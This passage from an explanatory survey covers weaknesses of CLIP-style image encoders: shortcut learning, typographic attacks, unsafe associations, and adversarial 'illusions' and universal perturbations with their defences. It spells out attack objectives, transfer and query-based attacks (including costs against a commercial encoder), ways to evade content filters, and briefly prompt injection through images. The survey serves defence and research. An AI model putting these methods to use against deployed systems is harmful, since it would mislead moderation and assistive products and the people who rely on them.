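If each image's patch contributions add up to its embedding, the $R_{pq}$ add up to the dot product of the two embeddings. A large $R_{pq}$ thus identifies two regions, one in each image, that make the embeddings similar. For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, these regions contained lettering on the scans instead of lungs.

The encoder may not be the only cause of the false alarms. In the classifier's training set, every COVID case came from GitHub and 94% of the healthy cases came from the NIH, so telling the two sources apart was almost enough to classify an image correctly. A classifier trained on such data could have the same problem with any encoder that preserves traces of an image's origin. Such cues are common in medicine. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a 2026 review, lists hospital identifiers and scanner properties among those that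 models exploit.

A test with photographs of trucks gives clearer evidence. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CLIP's embeddings to distinguish eight types of truck. BiLRP showed that a logo in the corner made the embeddings of two garbage truck pictures similar. Inserting a logo into every test image reduced accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. The accuracy of classifiers built on SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two encoders trained without text, hardly changed. Removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text restored accuracy to 85.0% without reducing it on the original pictures.

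SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on a different shortcut. In pictures of fish, they responded to the people holding the fish. On a test set where every picture included a person, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins.

Improving image quality can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. PatchCore finds manufacturing defects by comparing features from a pretrained image network. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 when researchers switched to a resizing method that produces smoother images. The system had been relying partly on fine pixel noise. Blurring the input images raised the score to 0.96.

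Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the learning method than to the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same picture, and a person in the centre is often enough to match them. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and visible text and faces help with this. This explanation is plausible, but CLIP also learned from different data, so comparing the encoders can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

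### Written words that override the object

Text in an image can also cause CLIP to misclassify what the image shows. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, credits Goh and colleagues with reporting in 2021 that CLIP classified an object with a handwritten label as whatever the label named. In tests of 99 vision-language models on SCAM, a later benchmark, misleading words in images lowered accuracy by 26% on average. Digitally added words had much the same effect as handwritten ones.

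People can cause the error deliberately, but it can also come from words that appear in ordinary photographs, such as those on shop signs, watermarks and price tags. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced the error to particular attention heads, the components of a transformer that pass information between patches. These heads copy information about written words into the class token, an extra vector from which CLIP computes the image's embedding. Information about the object builds up gradually through the network, whereas information about the word appears abruptly in the second half of the layers.

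The Dyslexify repair ranks a model's attention heads by how much of their attention goes to the part of a picture that contains writing. It then works down the list and switches off each head whose removal improves accuracy on pictures with misleading words. It stops before accuracy on ordinary pictures falls by a full percentage point. It switches off at most about a tenth of the heads and needs no further training.

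*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) finds the heads without labelled images. The method looks for heads that respond to photographs with little in common except lettering, then blocks the flow of information from the image patches through those heads. An adaptive version blocks a head only when its output is unusually strong. The paper compares both versions with Dyslexify and with Defense-Prefix, which adds a learned token to the captions. The table gives average object-recognition accuracy, in per cent, for five CLIP models. The last three columns give results for sets of pictures with misleading words.

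| Repair | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, always on | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, adaptive | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 |

All the repairs help considerably, but the models still misclassify about three in ten pictures in two of the three sets. The averages also don't show how unevenly the repairs reduce performance on ordinary pictures. On the largest model, the always-on version lost 2.9 points and the adaptive one lost 0.4.

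These errors can matter in medicine. Hufe and colleagues found that misleading words reduced a CLIP model's accuracy in diagnosing skin lesions by up to 22 points. Dyslexify recovered up to 19 of those points.

Dyslexify protects only the class token. Chatbots such as LLaVA also use the patch vectors, which still contain the written word, so the repair may give them little protection. Hufe and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who adapts to it, and argue that such a test isn't feasible because nobody can compute a gradient for the choice of words. But an attacker could still try different words, fonts and positions, and Hufe and colleagues themselves warn that someone might craft text to attract more attention from these heads.

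A repaired encoder is also less suited to products that need to read text, such as a search engine for scanned documents. Hufe and colleagues recommend their repaired encoder only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the value of being able to read text.

### Unsafe associations in web data

The web pages that supply training pairs for CLIP-like encoders include pornography, violence and demeaning descriptions of groups of people. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) describes two consequences for products that use these encoders. An unsafe prompt or image can lead a product to return more unsafe content, and a harmless prompt can also produce an unsafe result because of the associations the encoder has learned.

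The second consequence, harmful pictures from harmless text, is easier to call an error than the first, since a violent picture is the correct match for a violent query. I2P, a set of about 4,700 prompts that people had written for image generators, gives some evidence of it. Two language models judged only 12% and 22% of the prompts harmful, but image classifiers flagged 38% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from them. The size of the gap depends on which models are used, since another classifier, LlavaGuard, flagged 25%. The generator also learned from web images, so the encoder is only one possible source of the harmful content.

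Demographic associations need a different test. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* compares CLIP's responses to photographs of people with its responses to copies in which a black mask covers the person. Any association that remains after masking must come from the rest of the picture.

Safe-CLIP, a 2024 method from the same group as ShieldCLIP, trains the encoder to treat unsafe inputs like safe ones. Its training data consist of groups of four: a real photograph, its caption, an unsafe rewriting of the caption by a language model, and a picture generated from the rewriting. Let $f_0$ be the original encoder, which stays fixed, and $f$ the copy in training. For a safe input $x$ and its unsafe counterpart $\bar{x}$, two central terms of the loss are

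$$-\cos\big(f(x),f_0(x)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\cos\big(f(\bar{x}),f_0(x)\big)$$

The first loss term keeps the safe input's embedding where it was, so existing products can still use the encoder. The second moves the unsafe input's embedding to the place of the safe one. Further contrastive terms keep images and texts matched. When Poppi and colleagues removed those contrastive terms from ShieldCLIP, unsafe text queries no longer returned any harmful images, but unsafe image queries returned harmful texts every time.

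Safe-CLIP treats all generated text and images as unsafe, although a caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office. In 47.7% of the 195,000 groups that Poppi and colleagues collected for ShieldCLIP, the generated text, the generated image or both were safe. ShieldCLIP therefore labels the text and the image separately and moves only the embeddings of unsafe items. Automatic classifiers assign the labels, and people agreed with 86% of the text labels and 81% of the image labels.

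| Measure (%) | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | ShieldCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful first result, unsafe text query | 95.2 | 62.9 | 3.5 |
| Harmful first result, unsafe image query | 95.4 | 71.2 | 20.8 |
| Harmful pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P | 38.1 | 21.8 | 3.5 |
| Harmful captions from LLaVA for sexual images | 58.6 | 14.6 | 12.5 |
| Mean accuracy on six ordinary image tests | 80.2 | 73.4 | 78.6 |
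| Accuracy on Food-101, one of the six | 88.1 | 74.8 | 79.5 |

The retrieval figures come from ShieldCLIP's own test data, but ShieldCLIP also beat Safe-CLIP on the data made for Safe-CLIP, where 14.4% of its results for text queries were harmful, compared with 51.4% for Safe-CLIP. LlavaGuard, which was not used to label the training data, also classified fewer of the generated pictures as harmful. Training Safe-CLIP on the new data, or ShieldCLIP on the old, reduced the rate of harmful pictures on I2P to about 8%, so the new data and the new training method each account for much of the gain.

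ShieldCLIP loses an average of 1.7 points across ordinary images, but 8.6 on photographs of food. Builders should also test repairs with both text and image queries. On one set of real sexual images, another repair, SafeR-CLIP, returned no harmful results for text queries, but for image queries it returned harmful texts 70.3% of the time, more than the original CLIP's 65.6%.

### Should an encoder lose unsafe concepts?

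Poppi and colleagues favour repairing the encoder because one repair can protect several products. Kauffmann and colleagues make a similar case for correcting shortcuts in the encoder, since otherwise everyone who builds on it has to correct the same flaw. Repairs for unsafe content particularly benefit image generators, which have little need to represent a sexual or violent prompt faithfully if their owners don't want them to draw the image. These repairs also cover harmless prompts with unsafe associations.

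Tong and colleagues warn that correcting CLIP's embeddings would require retraining most products built on it. ShieldCLIP reduces this problem by keeping safe inputs close to their original embeddings. Stable Diffusion could use ShieldCLIP without retraining, but produced somewhat lower-quality images.

Repair can harm products that must recognise unsafe material. Poppi and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a sink full of red liquid. With the original encoder, LLaVA described apparent blood and suggested that someone was injured, but with Safe-CLIP or ShieldCLIP it described a sink filled with water. The second caption meets the goal of avoiding harmful text, but it would misinform a moderator or a blind user who relied on it.

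The accuracy figures don't include this loss because the six ordinary tests cover food, scenes and everyday objects, and none measures whether the encoder can still recognise violence or nudity. Poppi and colleagues needed separate classifiers for such content to label their data and score their results.

The repaired encoder is trained to move the embeddings of unsafe images towards those of safe ones, so a filter that uses it may no longer be able to tell them apart. It is safer to use the repaired encoder for generation and keep the original for moderation. A platform that moderates images with one encoder and searches them with the other would have to compute two embeddings for each image.

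## Images and sounds altered to carry a chosen meaning

An adversarial illusion is an image or sound that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that its embedding matches a chosen target from another modality. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the term, altered a recording of a barking dog until software that used its embedding treated it as a classical concert. They also altered thermal images of pedestrians so that ImageBind classified them as street scenes. The attacker can pick any input and any target, even if they are unrelated.

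An illusion changes an input's embedding, so it can affect every product that uses the encoder, whereas a classic adversarial example changes the output of one classifier, for instance by making it label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Illusions also differ from prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in an image for a chatbot to follow. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes such instructions overriding the user's request. Prompt injection only works on systems that follow instructions, and people can sometimes read the text in the image. An illusion contains no text and also works on systems that don't follow instructions, such as search engines.

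Each illusion pairs one input with one target, whereas a universal perturbation disturbs almost any image and a hub lies close to many unrelated queries.

### The attacker's objective

Let *f* be the encoder, *x* the original input, *y* the target and δ the change. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; 1-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(y)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_k|\le\varepsilon \;\text{ for every } k$$

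where $\delta_k$ is the change to the *k*-th pixel or audio value.

With white-box access, the attacker can use projected gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues took 100 ImageNet photographs, gave each a random wrong label as its target, and ran 7,500 steps per photograph. They attacked ImageBind and AudioCLIP, another open encoder for images, text and sound.

| Image and text compared | ImageBind: cosine | ImageBind: classified as that text (%) | AudioCLIP: cosine | AudioCLIP: classified as that text (%) |
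|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image, its own label | 0.29 | 67 | 0.14 | 27 |
| Unaltered image, target | 0.09 | 0 | 0.07 | 1 |
| Altered by up to 1/255, target | 0.57 | 93 | 0.36 | 90 |
| Altered by up to 4/255, target | 0.87 | 100 | 0.65 | 100 |
| Altered by up to 16/255, target | 0.96 | 100 | 0.78 | 100 |

In ImageBind, a typical photograph is about 73° from its own label, but an illusion that changes each pixel value by at most 16/255 is only about 17° from its target, so the target outranks the true label. Even with a limit of 1/255, a single brightness level per value, the altered images had twice the cosine similarity to the wrong label that photographs normally have to the right one.

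Sounds gave similar results. In ImageBind, altered clips retrieved the attacker's caption ahead of all others 48% of the time when the alteration was bounded at 0.01, and 99% at 0.05. Unaltered clips retrieved their own caption only 13% of the time. In AudioCLIP, a bound of 0.005 was enough for 90% success. The two models' bounds are not comparable, because ImageBind's applies to a spectrogram (a chart of loudness at each pitch over time) and AudioCLIP's to the sound wave. An attacker would still have to produce a sound with the altered spectrogram if a product using ImageBind accepted only recordings.

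Thermal images were slightly harder to attack. ImageBind already confused the only two classes, person and street, in 32% of unaltered images. The rate rose to 39% with changes of 1/255, 87% at 4/255 and 100% at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues suggest that thermal images are harder to attack partly because they have one channel instead of three, which leaves fewer values to change.

### Why the attacker need not know the product

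A product passes the embedding *f*(*x*) to another component, *g*, such as a classifier or an image generator. If *f*(*x* + δ) is nearly equal to *f*(*y*), then *g* should respond to the altered input as it would to the target *y*. The attacker doesn't use *g* to prepare the illusion, so the same illusion can work on products that don't exist yet.

The target also doesn't have to be in a modality the product accepts. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an app that describes pictures aloud for blind users. The app takes only images, but an attacker can still choose a sentence as the target because the encoder can embed sentences, so they don't have to find a picture with the meaning they want.

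In one test, researchers altered images to match an attacker's chosen target, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255 of its range. They passed the embeddings of these "illusions" to BindDiffusion, which generates images from ImageBind embeddings. A separate classifier assigned 64% of the generated images to the attacker's target. When BindDiffusion received the embeddings of unaltered photographs, 42% of its images were classified correctly, so the illusions conveyed their targets more reliably than the photographs conveyed their subjects. In another test, the researchers altered thermal images to match the text "A criminal with a gun" and asked the chatbot PandaGPT what was in them. GPT-4o judged about two thirds of the answers to describe something unsafe, compared with none for the original images.

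### When a close match is not enough

How closely an altered input must match its target depends on the product that uses the embedding. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the illusions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.26 with their targets. ImageBind's zero-shot classifier assigned 98% of them to the target, but none of the images BindDiffusion generated from them showed the target. When the average similarity was 0.37, 38% of the generated images showed it.

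A higher cosine does not always make an attack more successful. In *GapAttack*, Sawai and Zhou (2026) attacked ImageBind at 32/255 and passed the embeddings to a captioning network. They counted an attack as successful if the target was among the ten classes, out of 1,000, that best fitted the caption. The success rate rose from 22% at a cosine of 0.3 to 48% at 0.6, then fell to 45% at 0.7. With 100 images, a three-point drop could be chance, but a further experiment gives better evidence that success depends on more than the cosine.

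That experiment concerns the modality gap. Image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, so an attack that pulls an image towards a text also pulls it out of the region where images normally lie. Sawai and Zhou added a term to counteract this. Let *ĝ* be the vector of length 1 that points from the average image embedding towards the average text embedding. (For ImageBind, they averaged text and sound together.) Their attacker maximises

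$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(y)\big)+\lambda\,\hat g\cdot\big(f(y)-f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The added term favours embeddings that stay on the image side, and λ sets its weight. At the same cosine of 0.7, the term raised the success rate on ImageBind from 45% to 56% for captioning and from 81% to 90% for image generation. On a version of CLIP, it raised the best captioning success rate from 44% to 57%, but the rate was only 37% when a random direction replaced *ĝ*. Zero-shot classification succeeded almost every time with or without the term, and retrieval results were mixed.

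It remains unclear why captioners handle such embeddings better. Learning from image embeddings doesn't seem to explain it, because a captioner trained on text embeddings also did better with the image-side attack (72%, against 57% for a text-side one). A builder can't infer from a test of one product how an illusion will affect another, even if both use the same encoder.

### Attacks without the weights

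An attacker who cannot obtain the target's weights can prepare illusions on a surrogate model. Zhang and colleagues tried this with four encoders at a perturbation bound of 16/255. The table gives the percentage of illusions that each target classified as the attacker intended.

| Surrogate | ImageBind | OpenCLIP ViT | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100 | 0 | 0 |
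| OpenCLIP ViT | 100 | – | 1 | 0 |
| AudioCLIP | 0 | 0 | – | 92 |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 0 | 0 | 88 | – |
| Both OpenCLIP models | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |

OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP. ImageBind builds on a CLIP vision transformer (ViT), and AudioCLIP builds on a convolutional CLIP model, ResNet-50. Illusions therefore transferred between related models but almost never between models with different architectures.

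Optimising one illusion jointly against both OpenCLIP models made it work on all four encoders. This doesn't show that illusions transfer to an unfamiliar architecture, because each target either was one of the surrogates or was closely related to one. The AudioCLIP result also comes from a partly trained checkpoint that was probably still close to CLIP, and illusions did not transfer to the fully trained version. Still, a builder whose encoder is derived from a popular open checkpoint should assume that attackers have a good surrogate.

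With query access, the attacker can instead make random changes and keep those that bring the embedding closer to the target. This fooled zero-shot classification 98% of the time with ImageBind, after an average of 18,942 queries, and every time with AudioCLIP, after an average of 4,112.

Zhang and colleagues then attacked Titan, a commercial encoder from Amazon whose weights and design are secret. Random search alone succeeded on 30% of the images. A hybrid attack, which started the search from illusions prepared on surrogates, succeeded on 42%, although only 3% of those illusions worked before the search. The hybrid attack averaged 18,019 queries per image. At Amazon's price of $0.00006 per query, that came to $108.11 per 100 images, or about $2.60 per success.

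The 42% success rate on Titan comes from only 50 images, 21 of which succeeded, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 56%. The hybrid attack's advantage over random search could also be due to chance. But even a 29% success rate is a serious weakness when an attempt costs about a dollar. Higher prices offer some protection. Google then charged $0.0025 per image for its own embedding service, so the same number of queries there would have cost about $45 per attempt. A provider could also look for customers who submit thousands of nearly identical images.

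### Matching any text to any image

Salman and colleagues used their matching procedure to test whether arbitrary text could serve as a target. For embeddings of length 1, the procedure has the same objective as Zhang and colleagues' attack, because half the squared distance between two such embeddings equals 1 minus their cosine similarity. Salman and colleagues took small steps and measured the change to the image afterwards, instead of setting a perturbation bound.

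Using ImageBind, researchers altered ImageNet photographs to match toxic comments of one, two and three tokens (words or parts of words). They succeeded for all 68 one-token, 332 two-token and 592 three-token comments. They also matched a single picture to each of the 68 one-token comments in turn. In another demonstration, they altered web photographs of a stop sign, a junction, a bridge, a building and a tunnel, and ImageBind recognised all five as the sign "speed limit 70".

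To describe the image quality, they report the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{root-mean-square change}}$$

The peak signal-to-noise ratio averaged between 43 and 47 decibels, depending on the image and text collections, which corresponds to a typical change of 1.8 to 1.1 brightness levels out of 255. The structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images, averaged 0.98 or slightly more. The largest change to any single value averaged 0.09 for the one-token comments, or about 23/255 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and 0.03 for the three-token ones.

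Salman and colleagues counted a match as successful if ImageBind classified the altered image as the chosen text. That classification depends on the same similarity that the procedure had optimised. A success rate of 100% therefore shows that the optimisation always worked, but not that a captioner would produce the chosen text or that another encoder would match the altered image to it.

Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, tested whether other models recognize the attacker's target. They attacked six encoders, using 300 image-target pairs per condition, and ran the altered images through a ResNet-50 classifier. When the attacked encoder was standard CLIP or SigLIP, the target appeared among the classifier's top five predictions for only 1–2% of images, even at 64/255. The classifier could detect targets, since blending each photograph half and half with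 a real picture of the target raised the top-five rate by about 32 percentage points.

The rate was much higher for adversarially trained encoders, up to 29% at 64/255. This agrees with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that changing an image to match a target's representation in such a network also makes it look like the target.

Most illusions against ordinary encoders thus depend on traits specific to the encoder and similar models. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest this, since a separate classifier still labelled 77% of their altered ImageNet photographs correctly and none as the target. A moderation team could therefore check for illusions by comparing the encoder's output with that of an unrelated model. Yang and Zhou measured an outside classifier's output and did not test products that use SigLIP, so their result does not mean that SigLIP resists illusions.

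### Chatbots with newer encoders

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked several newer chatbots through their image encoders alone, moving the encoder's output for one image towards its output for another. These attacks are not strictly illusions, because their targets were images, but the mechanism is the same. The encoder made up between 1.6% and 18% of each chatbot's parameters, and the attacker needed no access to the rest. Another language model judged whether the chatbot's description matched the target (a targeted attack) or merely no longer matched the original (an untargeted one).

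| Chatbot | Targeted success at ε = 0.05 (%) | Targeted success at ε = 0.10 (%) | Untargeted success at ε = 0.05 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41 | 47 | 99.8 |
| FastVLM-7B | 26 | 28 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9 | 21 | 94 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2 | 2 | 93 |

The value 0.05 is about 13/255. The targeted rates are well below those for ImageBind, but Zini and colleagues ran only 50 steps per image, compared with Zhang and colleagues' 7,500. A longer attack might succeed more often, so Phi-3.5-Vision's 2% targeted rate is weak evidence that it is safe. Its 93% rate in the untargeted test shows that its encoder is easy to disturb.

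Other work also finds that disrupting a model is easier than steering it. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) compares attacks prepared on surrogate models and transferred to UniDiffuser, an image and text model. Five earlier methods fooled it 72% to 94% of the time, but produced the chosen target only 18% to 52% of the time. The more recent chatbot Qwen3-VL is also vulnerable to disruption. According to *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), a strong attack at 16/255 left it with 28.7% accuracy on captions and 37.9% on questions about images.

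An attacker who wants to hide a forbidden picture from a content filter may need only disruption, because it doesn't matter how the filter misclassifies the picture. Steering matters more in search or shopping, where the attacker wants the item to appear for particular queries.

### Compressing the input

Illusions depend on precise pixel values, so developers might try to destroy them by processing each image before embedding it. JPEG compression is the simplest option, because it discards fine detail that people hardly notice.

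Zhang and colleagues found that JPEG compression worked well as a defence until the attacker planned for it. They added a differentiable approximation of the compression to their optimisation and required the new illusions to match the target both before and after compression.

| Illusion at 16/255 | ImageBind: success (%) | ImageBind: cosine with target | AudioCLIP: success (%) | AudioCLIP: cosine with target |
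|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 0.77 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary, after JPEG | 5 | 0.17 | 27 | 0.07 |
| JPEG-resistant | 72 | 0.36 | 98 | 0.23 |
| JPEG-resistant, after JPEG | 88 | 0.40 | 94 | 0.21 |

Optimizing the altered images to survive JPEG compression roughly halved their cosine similarity with the target. That was still enough to fool a zero-shot classifier, but an image generator needs a closer match, so compression may give it some protection even against an attacker who prepares for it. Zhang and colleagues measured only classification in this test. In Sawai and Zhou's tests, which allowed pixel changes of up to 32/255, illusions not optimized for JPEG still reached, at best, 31% to 35% captioning success after compression.

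### Looking for unstable embeddings

A product can also check for tampering by making several altered copies of the input, for instance by blurring, tilting or flipping it, and testing whether their embeddings stay close to the original's. In ImageBind, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its copies was 0.88 for ordinary photographs and 0.37 for illusions, which makes them easy to separate. The average for JPEG-resistant illusions was 0.78, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that these evade the check because their scores overlap with those of ordinary images.

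The two sets of scores overlap only partially. If both followed bell curves with the reported spreads, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images would still catch a little under half of the JPEG-resistant illusions. But Zhang and colleagues optimised these illusions against JPEG alone. An attacker who also optimised against blurring and tilting would probably evade detection more often.

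False alarms are another problem. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six encoders from OpenAI and Meta and found that ordinary edits, such as compression and changes in brightness or contrast, also shift embeddings, so a photograph that a user has edited and reposted may fail the check. On a platform that receives millions of images a day, even a 5% false alarm rate would be unworkable unless the next step were automatic and used few resources.

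In *FoCLIP*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a more specific sign of alteration. They altered images to raise their CLIPScore, which uses CLIP's cosine similarity to rate how well an image fits a caption. Converting the altered images to greyscale lowered their scores by 63%, compared with 8.5% for the originals. A detector based on this drop was 91% accurate, but its thresholds were tuned on the same images used to evaluate it. They argue that an attacker could not easily keep both the colour and greyscale scores high, but they did not test this. Zhang and colleagues' success with JPEG is a reason to doubt it, since greyscale conversion is simpler to build into an attack.

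### Adding noise

Salman and colleagues propose adding random noise to an image and classifying it again. They report that noise changes the label of a matched image but not of an ordinary one. A defence called Test-Time Counterattack (TTC) uses almost the opposite sign. It adds weak noise and treats an image as suspicious if its embedding moves unusually little (*Beyond False Stability*, 2026). The two signs need not contradict each other, because the strength of the noise and the type of attack may both matter. But a detector that checks for only one sign could miss attacks that show the other.

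TTC also does poorly against stronger attacks. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), TTC classified 40.9% of unaltered images correctly, but only between 0.3% and 25.4% under seven attacks at 4/255. TTE, a defence that transforms the image at the time of use, has similar problems. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that TTE's accuracy fell to single digits at 4/255 and almost to zero at 16/255.

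More favourable results often come from easier tests. *FPT-Noise* (2025) raised CLIP's accuracy under attack by an average of 52 points, but the perturbations were limited to 1/255 and the attacker did not know about the defence. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also found that random noise greatly helped chatbots with standard CLIP encoders, with little loss of performance on clean images. Noise has few enough drawbacks to be worth using against careless attackers. However, *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) points out that existing defences of this kind remain vulnerable to attacks designed around them.

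### Rebuilding the image

The most promising results come from a method that rebuilds the image before embedding it. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) passed Zhang and colleagues' illusions through a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it with some randomness. They made ten reconstructions of each image, ran the product on all ten, and took a majority vote.

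Without the rebuilding defence, 62% of the images that BindDiffusion generated from the illusions matched the attacker's target. With it, none did, and 43% matched the original subject, about the same as for unaltered photographs without the defence. JPEG compression also reduced the attacker's success to zero in the same tests, but only 25% of the generated images matched the original subject. Against attackers who don't expect a defence, the main advantage of rebuilding over compression is therefore that the product keeps working properly.

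Akbarian and colleagues measured 0.3 seconds of extra processing, under 2% of the 18 seconds their whole image-generation pipeline took. The extra time would matter far more for a search engine. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* reports that CLIP processes an image in 3.4 milliseconds, so rebuilding could make indexing many times slower.

They also tested an attacker who knows about the autoencoder and optimises through it. Every attempt had failed after 3,000 steps. They counted an attempt as successful only if its cosine similarity with the target reached 0.8. This threshold is strict, since attacks on the undefended system had succeeded with an average similarity of 0.52. It probably made little difference, because most attempts ended below 0.19, further from the target than a typical photograph is from its own label.

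This evidence is stronger than that for most defences of this kind, but it covers only one attack method. Akbarian and colleagues say the attack failed partly because the autoencoder disrupted the gradients that guide it. An attacker can sometimes overcome this disruption with an approximation, as Zhang and colleagues did for JPEG, or with random search, which uses no gradients and worked on Titan. Attackers with full access could still defeat MagNet, an earlier defence that also purified inputs, by adapting their attacks to it.

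## How one encoder's weakness reaches many products

An inherited vulnerability is a weakness that a product gets from its encoder. BindDiffusion and PandaGPT both inherited one from ImageBind. Zhang and colleagues prepared their illusions using only ImageBind, and the illusions fooled both systems.

The argument that one weak encoder puts many products at risk has three premises:

1. Many products use the same encoder or close relatives of it.
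2. Builders leave the encoder's weights mostly unchanged.
3. The later stages of a product have no information about the image except the encoder's output.

### When the premises hold

Several open chatbots share encoders. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, while BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 use an image encoder from EVA-CLIP, a later CLIP family. Recent models vary more. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL each have a different encoder. This variety makes attacks harder but doesn't stop them. In a preliminary test in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a paper on AI agents that must respect a price limit, an attack succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternVL's encoder.

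Developers usually build a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, without changing the image encoder. According to *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), they often train the projector, which connects the encoder to the language model, and then train the projector and language model together. Some developers also retrain the encoder, so an attack on the public checkpoint may no longer work. Light retraining may not stop the attack, however. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 checkpoints of one Llama language model, fine-tuned on three datasets. Their internal vectors had average cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models, and attacks on one checkpoint's internal vectors often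 worked on the others. The study tested language models, and image encoders may behave differently.

In most chatbots, the language model never receives the pixels, so its only evidence about an image is the encoder's output. Some products have a second source. According to *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), for example, the robot model OpenVLA can combine features from DINOv2 and SigLIP, so an attack on SigLIP alone may leave the DINOv2 features intact.

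### One pattern for many encoders

Unlike an illusion, a universal perturbation works on almost any image, so an attacker can compute one pattern of pixel changes and reuse it. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for a pattern that would also work on encoders they had not used to prepare it. They minimised

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x)\big)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_j|\le \tfrac{12}{255}\;\text{ for every } j$$

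where the $f_i$ are *k* surrogate encoders and the average runs over ordinary photographs *x*. The pattern δ is the same for every photograph. The method, X-Transfer, works as follows.

1. Assemble a search space of public encoders. Huang and colleagues used search spaces of 16, 32 and 64.
2. Add the current pattern to a batch of photographs.
3. Select a few encoders, giving priority to those that the pattern has disturbed least.
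4. Adjust the pattern to reduce the average similarity between the altered and original embeddings in those encoders, keep it within the bound, and repeat.

The selection in step 3 uses a score for each encoder:

$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

Here $R_i$ is a running average of the similarity that remains after the alteration, $n_i$ is the number of times the method has selected encoder *i*, and *n* is the total number of selections. Encoders that still resist the alteration have a high $R_i$, and the square root raises the score of those that the method has rarely selected.

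Selecting a few encoders at each step saves a lot of computation. With 16 encoders to choose from, using one per step took 0.3 GPU-days and worked about as well as using all 16 at every step, which took 8 GPU-days. Having several different surrogate encoders accounts for about nine tenths of the improvement over using a single one, and the selection rule accounts for the rest. A pattern prepared on a single encoder scored 48.4% on the paper's main measure, compared with 66.9% when encoders were chosen at random from the 16 and 69.2% when the selection rule chose them.

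Huang and colleagues tested the patterns on nine other encoders. They define the success rate as the share of the original score that the pattern removes, so a success rate of 63% on ImageNet would mean that an encoder's accuracy fell from 75% to about 28%.

| Pattern prepared on | Classification, mean of eight datasets (%) | ImageNet (%) | Finding the text for an image (%) | Finding the image for a text (%) |
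|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 51.6 | 40.4 | 43.8 | 35.7 |
| 1 encoder | 48.4 | 31.2 | 42.3 | 34.5 |
| 16 encoders | 69.2 | 56.0 | 63.7 | 58.8 |
| 32 encoders | 73.6 | 62.8 | 70.1 | 65.7 |
| 64 encoders | 75.6 | 63.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |

None of the nine targets was in the search spaces, but some closely related models were. The 64 surrogates included a slightly different version of the EVA-CLIP target, trained on the same dataset, and several smaller MetaCLIP models trained on the same data as the MetaCLIP target. The results are therefore more informative about products that use popular encoder families than about products that use unusual encoders.

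The patterns look to people like buildings mixed with nonsense lettering, but CLIP classifies them differently. On a dataset of scenes, it labelled 31% of the altered pictures "cheese factory". When the researchers used encoders fine-tuned on aerial photographs as surrogates, the pattern resembled aerial photographs, even though they had optimised it on ImageNet pictures. This suggests that encoders trained on similar data share weaknesses, which would help explain why the attack works on encoders outside the search space.

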